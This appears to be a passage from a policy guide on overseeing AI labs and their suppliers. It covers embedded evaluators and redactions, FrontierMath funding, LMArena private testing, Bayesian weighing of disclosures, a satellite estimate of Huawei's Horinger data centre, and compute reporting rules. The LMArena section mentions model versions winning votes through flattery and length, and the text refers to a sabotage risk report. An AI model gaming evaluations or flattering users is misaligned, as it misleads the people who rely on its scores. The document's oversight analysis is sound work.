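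Now suppose the evaluators always tell readers when a lab has removed something important. The 56 reports with neither a serious finding nor a notice are all reliable. The other 34 have a notice, and 10 of those (29%) omit a serious finding. An overseer can concentrate on these 34 and ask the labs for the missing evidence. The labs also have a reason to redact less, because every notice can lead to questions.

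The right is worth much less if the evaluator uses it selectively or can't describe what is missing. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing information it had agreed to protect. A good notice identifies any conclusion the redactions affected. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, for example, Sato listed the redacted material: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of it had affected the conclusions.

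An evaluator can also check a lab's redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR drafts of the risk report with and without redactions. An evaluator who has read both versions can say whether the public one is misleading. METR found the problem with "not yet by a factor of 2" this way a year later.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

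Anthropic announced terms for METR's embedded team on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own programme in mid-November. Both offer more generous terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they differ in how much the evaluators can see.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for six people | A scope agreed with each organisation |
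| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. This should help METR learn things that Anthropic did not think to tell it, whereas an agreed scope lets OpenAI exclude an uncomfortable subject from the start.

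Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so an overseer should not assume that their reports come with the same guarantee.

Delay could matter almost as much as redaction. OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication. A delay of a few weeks may be justified if a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI is still fixing. But if a report appears three months after a model's release, its warning may come too late to affect anyone's decision to use the model. Assessors should publish the date they finished their work and say whether the lab asked them to wait.

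The November study suggests how disagreements between METR and Anthropic are settled. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could object and tell readers, but it had no one to appeal to. A neutral referee who could read the disputed passage would be a considerable improvement. Anyone relying on a report from OpenAI's programme should ask who decides what counts as confidential and who paid the assessor.

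Anthropic says that, to avoid conflicts of interest, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is sensible, but it wouldn't stop a lab from owning part of its competitor's evaluator, as Anthropic does with Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. It also doesn't cover an evaluator's next job. During the November study, one member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

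### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading lab admit embedded evaluators such as METR to verify its safety commitments, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not such a check, because it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also thinks the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

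Gyges takes some of his evidence from METR, which has acknowledged that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Accountants are generally not allowed to audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the same rules.

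He is clearly right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their questions, whereas Anthropic could drop METR's check of its computing halfway through. He is also right to worry about the number of staff, since two and a half full-time people can't follow everything that happens at a company of Anthropic's size, and six are better but still few.

His case on independence is weaker. METR's friendships don't seem to have made it unwilling to criticise Anthropic, since it rejected the reasoning in the February risk report and told readers that the August report's wording was less informative than it should have been. Friendships might still affect which problems METR pursues, and readers couldn't tell that from a published report. The suggestion that Anthropic intended to sabotage oversight goes well beyond the evidence.

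METR has never claimed to be a regulator, and it warned readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation not to rely on it for formal accountability. Cotra's more interesting reply is that evaluators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. They could also see which evaluators were too friendly to the labs. She thinks anyone who reads METR's Hugging Face investigation carefully can interpret it about as well as she can, though METR didn't publish its prompts or code.

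By that standard, the Hugging Face report was a success and the November report on Anthropic was much less successful. Cotra's proposal depends on labs allowing publication, so it doesn't really answer Gyges's point about authority. An overseer can reasonably use METR's reports as evidence without treating METR's presence in a lab as proof that somebody has the lab under control.

NPR reported that critics made a similar complaint about OpenAI's programme, but OpenAI has a longer history of outside testing than most labs. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets outside teams use their own methods. But choosing their own methods does little to help evaluators judge internal practices if they can test only the model.

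### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Evaluation contractors also build the benchmarks that labs use to advertise their models, and the funding for this work can be harder to see. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models then solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

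The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people learned of this only in January 2025, after an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that some mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have.

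There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a lab can benefit from test questions without training on them. If its researchers chose between two methods based on benchmark results, the model's score would rise more than its general ability. To judge the 25%, readers in December needed to know about OpenAI's access, but Epoch had agreed by contract not to tell them sooner.

Epoch behaved better once it was free to speak. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10%. Epoch explained that its result did not disprove OpenAI's earlier, higher figure, because OpenAI might have used more computing or different software around the model, and Epoch had used a newer version of the benchmark with more problems. OpenAI also said that the released model differed from the one it had tested in December. Epoch published a much lower score for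 the company that paid for the benchmark, which is good evidence of its honesty. An overseer should still ask any benchmark's developer who funded it, who has seen the answers, and whether a contract limits what the developer can say about the funding or the access.

### LMArena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

LMArena runs a popular public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. Labs care about the ranking because customers and journalists do.

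In April 2025 Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million of these contests involving 243 models. They found that LMArena let some labs test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the contest data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

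Private testing can raise a score through luck. Suppose a lab submits 27 equally good versions, and the votes measure each one's score with a typical random error of 10 points. The top-scoring version will, on average, appear about 20 points better than it is. Private testing can also raise a score by helping the lab learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from the arena, and its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which they described as a relative gain of 112%.

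LMArena rejected much of the study. It said that any developer could test private versions, that it had published its policy a year earlier, and that it listed scores only for models the public could use. It argued that choosing the best version is not cheating if that version really is better, and that new votes after release would correct a lucky score. It also said that the 112% gain came from the automated test, not human votes, and that the study had undercounted open models by leaving out well-known ones such as Meta's Llama.

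LMArena's point about luck is good, because new votes gradually remove random error. Its answer about learning what voters like is much less convincing. A version that wins votes through length, flattery or a cheerful tone will keep winning them, so more votes won't correct its ranking. That same month, Meta took second place with an "experimental" version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that Meta had released, it ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its policy and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

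Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller lab that competes in the ranking and had tested its own models privately. LMArena needed the labs to keep supplying models, and in May 2025 it announced $100 million in investment. Outsiders could still examine the dispute on its merits because LMArena had published much of its voting data and the researchers had explained how they reached their figures. An overseer who sees a high ranking in a lab's press release should ask how many versions the lab tested and whether the top-ranked version is the one on sale.

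## Weigh and cross-check a new disclosure

When a supplier makes a new claim, an overseer has to decide how far to believe it and what to check next. The supplier's past statements help, but few suppliers have answered the same question often enough to have a useful record. The main task is to estimate how likely the supplier would have been to make the claim if it were false.

### Put numbers on the statement

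Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a chipmaker's products are reaching barred buyers. The chipmaker publicly denies it. The official believes it would do so with probability 0.95 if there were no diversion and 0.80 if there were, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. The rule for updating is:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

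A 50% chance of "no diversion" means odds of 1 to 1. The denial raises those odds to 1.19 to 1, which is a 54% chance.

Now suppose that the official hears no denial but receives a confidential report from the chipmaker saying that diversion is taking place. The chipmaker would file this report with probability 0.30 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 30, and the official's belief in diversion rises from 50% to 97%. (The 0.80 and the 0.30 can add up to more than 1 because a company may deny diversion to reporters and still report it to officials.)

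The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| What the official hears | Probability if there is diversion | Probability if there is none | Belief in diversion before | Belief in diversion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.80 | 0.95 | 50% | 46% |
| Denial that would be hard to make falsely | 0.20 | 0.95 | 50% | 17% |
| Report | 0.30 | 0.01 | 50% | 97% |
| Report from a more reluctant chipmaker | 0.15 | 0.01 | 50% | 94% |
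| Report from a chipmaker prone to false alarms | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50% | 75% |
| Report to an official who thought diversion unlikely | 0.30 | 0.01 | 5% | 61% |

The official should look for reasons why the chipmaker might file a mistaken report. It might want to punish a reseller that had started selling a competitor's chips, for example, or its lawyers might report every faint suspicion to protect the company. The chipmaker would also keep quiet about most real diversion, but that hardly matters compared with the risk of false alarms.

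Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so it helps to try a pessimistic value as well as a likely one. If the chance of a false report were 0.05 instead of 0.01, belief in diversion would rise only to 86%. An official who wanted to be 90% sure before suspending a licence would then need more evidence.

### Why interested talk conveys so little

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who has to act on it. If the two want somewhat different things, the speaker in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. The listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

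*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple version in which the speaker always wants the listener's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount. Suppose a lab has ordered chips from a cloud host, and investors consider every number up to 100,000 equally likely. The host knows the number and wants investors to believe it is 10,000 higher. Investors know this, so they can't trust an exact figure. A host with an order for 40,000 chips would say 50,000, investors would subtract 10,000 from whatever it said, and the host would then have reason to say 60,000.

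The host can credibly tell them only whether the order is above or below 30,000. If it says "below", their best guess is 15,000, and if it says "above", their best guess is 65,000. A host with an order for exactly 30,000 would like them to believe 40,000. Both guesses are 25,000 away from that, so it has no preference between the two statements. A host with a smaller order prefers the lower guess and one with a larger order prefers the higher guess, so neither has a reason to lie.

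If the host wanted to exaggerate by only 2,000 chips, it could credibly disclose which of five ranges the chip count fell in. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25,000 or more, investors could learn nothing from its disclosure.

A chipmaker talking to export officials may be in a worse position than this host, because it wants them to believe there is no diversion whether or not there is. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk conveys no information when the speaker always prefers the same one of two decisions. A denial from such a speaker therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

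The denial in the first example did slightly better than that because lying usually carries some risk for a company. Investors may sue it, or an employee may contradict it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes lying without consequences and being unable to lie as the two ends of a continuum. An overseer can push a supplier towards the honest end by asking it to repeat a press statement in a signed filing, with penalties for falsehood, and a refusal would also be informative.

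### When silence is informative

At the other extreme, the speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say "at least 50" or say nothing, but can't overstate the number because the buyer will count the apples later. A seller with 60 apples would not say "at least 50", since "at least 60" would fetch a higher price. The buyer should therefore take "at least 50" to mean exactly 50, and silence to mean the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to reveal the true number.

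Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached essentially the same result and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. By this reasoning, if a cloud host publishes three of its ten security audits, a customer should assume the other seven went no better than the worst of the three.

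This argument assumes that a supplier is free to disclose what it knows and that outsiders know it has information, but suppliers often don't meet these conditions. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can tell when the seller is concealing something. But an NDA can stop a supplier from revealing good news as well as bad, and outsiders often don't know what the supplier saw. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, similarly suggested that company managers can stay silent because investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to disclose.

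Suppose a lab has promised to stay below a computing limit, an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that it broke the promise, and the lab's cloud host has said nothing. If the lab kept the promise, the host would publish proof of this whenever it had the records and was free to do so. If the lab broke the promise, the host would say nothing.

| Chance that the host could have published good news | Belief, after its silence, that the lab broke its promise |
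|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% |

If there is a 50% chance that the host kept suitable records and an independent 20% chance that its contract lets it publish them, there is only a 10% chance that it could have published good news, so its silence is almost no evidence of bad news. The overseer could ask the host whether the records exist and ask the lab to waive the NDA for this one question. If the host confirmed that they exist, the lab granted the waiver, and the host still produced nothing, its silence would be strong evidence of bad news. An evaluator's right to mention redactions helps in a similar way, because it lets readers see that something is missing.

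Silence is also stronger evidence for some people than for others. In the chipmaker example, the official would receive no report with probability 0.99 if there were no diversion and 0.70 if there were. Not receiving one should therefore raise the official's belief in "no diversion" from 50% to 59%, a larger increase than the public denial produced. A journalist who could not know whether the chipmaker had filed a report would learn nothing from the silence.

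### Cross-check the claim

Once the claim is precise enough to test, an overseer should write down what would refute it before looking for more evidence. For example, if a chipmaker says that all the chips it sold to a customer are in one Malaysian data centre, an inspector's count could prove it wrong. Writing this down first makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

The next step is to find a source with a different interest, preferably one that would gain if the first source were wrong. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica recount a result that, when facts can be verified, the whole truth comes out if someone who knows it wants it known, whatever it is. A chipmaker would like to prove that there is no diversion, and a competitor would like to prove the opposite. But the competitor may know nothing about the chipmaker's customers, and then it can offer only a second opinion.

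If two suppliers know the same fact, the overseer can question them separately and threaten that, if their answers disagree, it will respond in a way both would dislike, such as with a long inspection. Wolitzky shows that such a threat can make it in both suppliers' interest to answer honestly, although he warns that the assumptions are not necessarily realistic. For instance, a chipmaker and a cloud host could agree beforehand on a false delivery figure.

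The second source must also have learned the fact independently. The overseer should ask how that source knows and trace the answer to a person who saw the event or a document written at the time. If two sources give the same unusually precise figure, one may have copied it from the other. For example, Nvidia may have copied the figure of 2.788 million chip-hours in its internal records from DeepSeek's published count.

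Finally, the overseer should compare the claim with physical or official records:

| Record | What it can help to establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | The most chips a site could run | Who uses them and for what |
| Satellite images | When a building went up and whether it appears to be running | What is inside |
| Customs data | A sudden rise in a country's imports of servers | The model of chip and its final user |
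| Court files | Names, dates and orders, especially after a guilty plea | Whether untested allegations are true, and cases nobody caught |
| Company accounts | Revenue, spending commitments and dependence on large customers | The customers' names and the number of chips |

A supplier may have provided the information in an official record. Exporters fill in their own customs declarations, and Hsu, who pleaded guilty in the Texas smuggling case, had falsified shipping papers. A satellite image is harder to falsify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings of data centres vary in accuracy, and treats images as additional, independent evidence that can make the listings more credible.

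### A worked case: Huawei's Horinger data centre

Huawei made and owns the chips in its large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, so an overseer can't compare its figures with those of a separate cloud host. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) presents an estimate of the site's capacity that Epoch AI made mostly from external evidence.

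Epoch bought high-resolution satellite images and identified the type, size and number of cooling units at each building. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building's cooling limits how much computing equipment it can run. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch excluded a group of almost identical buildings in the campus's northern zone because they had far fewer cooling towers, which suggests they don't house powerful AI chips.

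Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which the organisation updates as new evidence arrives, dates the first sign of full operation at three of the buildings to June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. To tell whether the buildings were running, Epoch looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. To allow for empty racks, it applied the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which gives an estimated 170 megawatts in use at the three buildings.

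The images can't show which chips are inside. Epoch inferred this from its own estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. It estimated that there are about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C performs about as well as 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, so the newer chips are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Including the older ones brings the total to 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

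#### How independent is the estimate?

The estimate uses satellite images, but it isn't fully independent of Huawei, because the figure of 0.76 comes from the company's own disclosures. Huawei has a reason to make its chips look better than they are. If the true figure were 0.6, the total would fall to roughly 65,000, still well within Epoch's interval.

Cottier and Bye also check whether the result is plausible, and find that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. This check would have caught an absurd answer, such as more chips at one site than Huawei had sold in total. But it uses the same sales estimates that Epoch had used to decide which chips were there, so it can't reveal whether those estimates are wrong.

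A local government announcement is more independent of the images. It said the fourth building had completed an official acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. This supports Epoch's view that construction had finished, but doesn't show that the building was running. Epoch allowed three more months for installing servers and estimated that operation would begin in late December.

#### What the estimate can settle

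The interval is wide but narrow enough for some purposes. Cottier and Bye put the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times Horinger's. If that is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of that capacity. An overseer can be fairly confident that Horinger is far behind, but less confident that it has under a tenth as much, as Cottier and Bye also state.

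The estimate could also test a statement from Huawei. Suppose Huawei announced that the four buildings were running 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. Epoch's figures imply about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it, so they would need around 450 megawatts. The buildings have cooling for only 286 megawatts, so the claim would be false unless Epoch had badly misjudged the cooling or the power each chip needs. A claim of 110,000 chips would pass this test but could still be false. The images also couldn't show which companies used the chips or whether they were training models.

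Epoch has published its calculations and made predictions that later images could refute. If several images from the spring of 2027 show no moving fans, vapour or parked cars at the fourth building, Epoch's timetable was probably wrong. Epoch also expects a fifth building with AI chips to be running by February 2028 and the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s. A supplier that wants people to believe its forecasts could also publish its calculations and make predictions that others can check.

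### Common mistakes

A reader can easily count one source twice. In September, TechNode (2026) reported, crediting Bloomberg, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reported the same plan and attributed it to people familiar with the project, not to DeepSeek. Suppose a reader who thought the plan 50% likely saw three such articles and gave each a likelihood ratio of 3. The reader's belief should rise to 96% if the articles were independent, but only to 75% if they all repeated one report.

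Physical evidence would add more than another article would. Epoch's projection for the next building at Horinger implies about 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT chip, so 160,000 chips would need roughly 280 megawatts. Cooling equipment on that scale at DeepSeek's site would be separate evidence for the plan. It wouldn't show that DeepSeek meant to train models there, since TechNode says the chips are for answering users' requests.

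Another mistake is to treat a denial as a finding without considering how thorough the search behind it was. If an honest search had an 80% chance of detecting diversion and found nothing, confidence that there was no diversion should rise from 50% to 83%. If the search had only a 10% chance, confidence should rise to just 53%.

People also treat silence as guilt, especially when they already distrust the supplier, but it is also common to suspect silence too little. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could reveal or withhold information that another player needed. The informed players tended to withhold bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of their silence unless they received repeated feedback. An overseer could easily make both errors, by condemning a host whose NDA forbids any answer and trusting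 one that never publishes its records despite having the lab's permission.

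## Choose how suppliers should report

A legislator or regulator can decide in advance what suppliers report, to whom and how often, instead of relying on what they volunteer. There are five main arrangements. Suppliers can make voluntary public statements or report in confidence to a government body. The law can require them to identify customers and report large or suspicious use, or it can protect their workers who report. Suppliers can also send their records to a trusted body that publishes only totals.

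### When to make a supplier police its customers

Some of these arrangements ask a company to inform on the people who pay it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who do not commit misconduct themselves but could disrupt it by refusing to cooperate, such as the accountants of a fraudulent company. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which in plain terms are:

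1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The third party has too little reason of its own to stop it.
3. The third party can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could do business with.
4. The law can get the third party to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers. His conditions are for imposing liability, which is harsher than a duty to report, so a reporting rule can be justified by a somewhat weaker case.

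Smuggling meets the first condition better than most misconduct by a large US lab, because a shell company can disappear before anyone fines it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are easy to find and can afford to pay. A fine still does not deter a lab that expects not to be caught, but a supplier's report could change that expectation. The second condition is easy to meet, because hosts and chipmakers profit from the sales they would have to question.

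Cloud hosts and data vendors differ on the third condition. Few hosts can offer a lab 100,000 chips on one fast network, but a lab that wants 3,000 biology exercises can order them from another vendor or have its own models write them, so a reporting duty on vendors would probably just move the work elsewhere. On the fourth condition, a host already counts chip-hours for its bills, but neither a host nor a vendor can easily find out what a finished model will be used for. Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, similarly proposes that a host's duties should depend on its knowledge, its control, its leverage over the customer and the likely harm.

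A badly written duty can also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous activity. Zittrain recounts two American cases about defamatory messages online. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, believing that the company could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen messages, and acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive. Congress later changed the law, but a rule that punished only hosts that knew of a dangerous training run would create the same incentive. A host could avoid the duty by encouraging customers to use confidential computing, so that it never learned of such a run.

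### What happened in other trades

#### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which was less than proper measurements would have cost at most plants, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

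In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the state regulator for two years. In two industrial regions, they took all 473 plants that had to hire a private auditor and put a random half under new rules. Plants under the new rules had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Each reading had a 20% chance of being checked by an independent agency, which visited unannounced and measured the same pollutant at the same place. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

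Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit when 59% did. The new rules made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. The plants then cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

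The old system resembles the way labs choose evaluation contractors, and a central pool would be fairly easy to copy. Labs could pay a levy to a public body, which would pay whoever tests their models. The surprise checks would work only for things that a second person can measure, such as chip-hours or whether a safety test took place, and not for the judgement that a lab's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment would also be harder, because few organisations can test frontier models and some have ties to particular labs.

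Legislators who copy only one of the four changes shouldn't expect the whole effect. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. The plants also had reason to fear their regulator, which could close them or cut off their electricity. An honest report about a lab will have much less effect if no official acts on it.

#### Banks and suspicious transactions

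A reporting duty without penalties is likely to produce very few reports. US law has long required banks to report certain transactions. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

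Penalties can also be too high. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models banks that pay a fine if they fail to report money laundering. As the fine rises, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious, and officials find it harder to pick out the real cases.

Suppose, with invented figures, that filing a report costs a cloud host $2,000 and failing to report a real violation costs it $1 million. It should report any customer with more than a 0.2% chance of breaking the law:

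cut-off = cost of a report / fine = $2,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.2%

With a fine of $100 million, the cut-off falls to 0.002%, and the host will report almost everyone. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. An $18,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $20,000, and with the $1 million fine, the cut-off would rise to 2%.

Evidence from Italy suggests that closer supervision need not flood officials with useless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can see whether a bank has a sensible process, while a fine for each missed case also punishes the bank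 for bad luck.

Banks handle enormous numbers of payments, but only a few cloud customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. If the law required cloud hosts to report every customer above a fixed amount of computing, officials would receive a short list and hosts wouldn't have to guess whom to report. Over-reporting would return if the law instead required hosts to report customers with suspicious purposes.

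#### Opioid distributors

US rules require drug distributors to tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about suspicious orders of controlled drugs, including orders of unusual size or frequency. Distributors sold a countable product to customers they could identify, much as chipmakers and hosts do, but they still failed badly at reporting. The Justice Department said in 2017 that McKesson, one of the largest distributors, had handled more than 1.6 million orders in Colorado over five years and reported 16 as suspicious. A congressional investigation found that distributors had sent nearly nine million opioid pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

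In 2008, when its yearly revenue was around $100 billion, McKesson had already paid $13 million to settle similar allegations. It paid another $150 million in 2017. The government also handled the reports poorly. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that most distributors sent their reports to local DEA offices and that these reports did not reach the agency's central database.

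A distributor also saw only its own sales, so a pharmacy could hide the total size of its orders by splitting them among several distributors. In a national settlement worth up to $21 billion, the three largest distributors agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their data and shares it with them and with state regulators. A cloud host likewise sees only its own part of a training run that a lab splits among several hosts.

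The opioid rules' test of "unusual size" would work badly for AI. A drug distributor could compare orders from Kermit with those from thousands of other small towns, but a host has only a handful of frontier customers, and nearly every order from them is the largest yet. A fixed threshold would be much easier to apply and enforce.

### The five arrangements

#### Voluntary public statements

Under voluntary public reporting, a supplier decides what to publish and when. This costs a regulator nothing and a supplier very little, but it fails because suppliers publish good news and vague denials, as Nvidia's statements about diversion showed.

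An overseer can get a supplier to commit to publishing the same set of figures every quarter, before anyone knows what they will be. Nvidia, for example, could commit to publishing how many customer sites it inspected, how many chips it could not find and how many buyers it cut off. If Nvidia then skipped a bad quarter, people would notice, and the missing report would itself be informative.

#### Confidential reports to a government body

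In voluntary confidential reporting, a supplier tells officials what it would not tell the public. A cloud host might report that a customer gave a false identity, or a data vendor might ask whether an order for virology exercises is cause for concern. The government needs a secure place to keep the reports and a few staff who understand the subject. Suppliers need legal protection, because the Stored Communications Act limits what cloud hosts can voluntarily tell the government about their customers.

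Suppliers still decide what to report. A host that also builds models might be quicker to report a rival than a customer in which it owns shares. Officials may also ignore a report, and nobody outside would know. The body could reduce that risk by publishing the number and kinds of reports it received each year and how many it investigated.

#### A duty to identify customers and report their use

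A know-your-customer rule would require suppliers to report. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that US hosts should check the identity and owners of any customer approaching a set threshold of computing, keep records, and report customers that match profiles the government defines as high-risk. They suggested starting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train the best models of the time, such as GPT-4, so that the rule would cover only a few customers. Hosts would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a host to stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

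In 2024, Heim and colleagues developed the idea into four roles for hosts: securing the labs' models against theft, keeping records, verifying some of what customers said, and enforcing rules by withholding computing. They treat reporting as a separate step. A host could keep records and hand them over only when officials made a lawful demand, or the law could require it to report every very large training run without being asked. Disclosing records only on demand would be less intrusive, but it would help only officials who already knew what to ask for.

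Reporting should cost far less than banking rules because it would involve so few customers. Egan and Heim put the cost of banking rules to US financial institutions at $40.7 billion in 2022. The reporting threshold needs regular revision because Egan and Heim expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest runs would grow between eightfold and 64-fold in three years, and a threshold that once covered a few customers would cover many more.

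On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule, which it did not finalize, that would have required US hosts to identify foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, notes that each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided which models could be used for malicious purposes.

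President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks had a second basis in an order from the end of his first term, but Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have created a broader duty by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

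Two export control bills are before Congress. The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a means of verifying their location. It would also require exporters to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they received credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. This reporting duty may matter more than the tracking, since it would make it much riskier for Nvidia to say "we have no evidence" carelessly. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the department apply export controls to foreign customers who use chips over the internet. Companies that host chips would have to know who their customers were to comply, though the bill would not directly require them to report.

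This kind of duty fails when customers hide behind other companies or stay just below the threshold. Egan and Heim hoped a new federal register of company owners would expose shell companies, but the Treasury exempted US-formed companies from it in March 2025. They also recommended spot checks, which seem more important now.

#### Protected reporting by workers

A worker at a vendor, host or evaluation contractor can tell an official with power to investigate, such as a state attorney general, what the employer would rather not report. This arrangement is the only one of the five that does not depend on the supplier's management, but whistleblower law still leaves many workers at suppliers unprotected.

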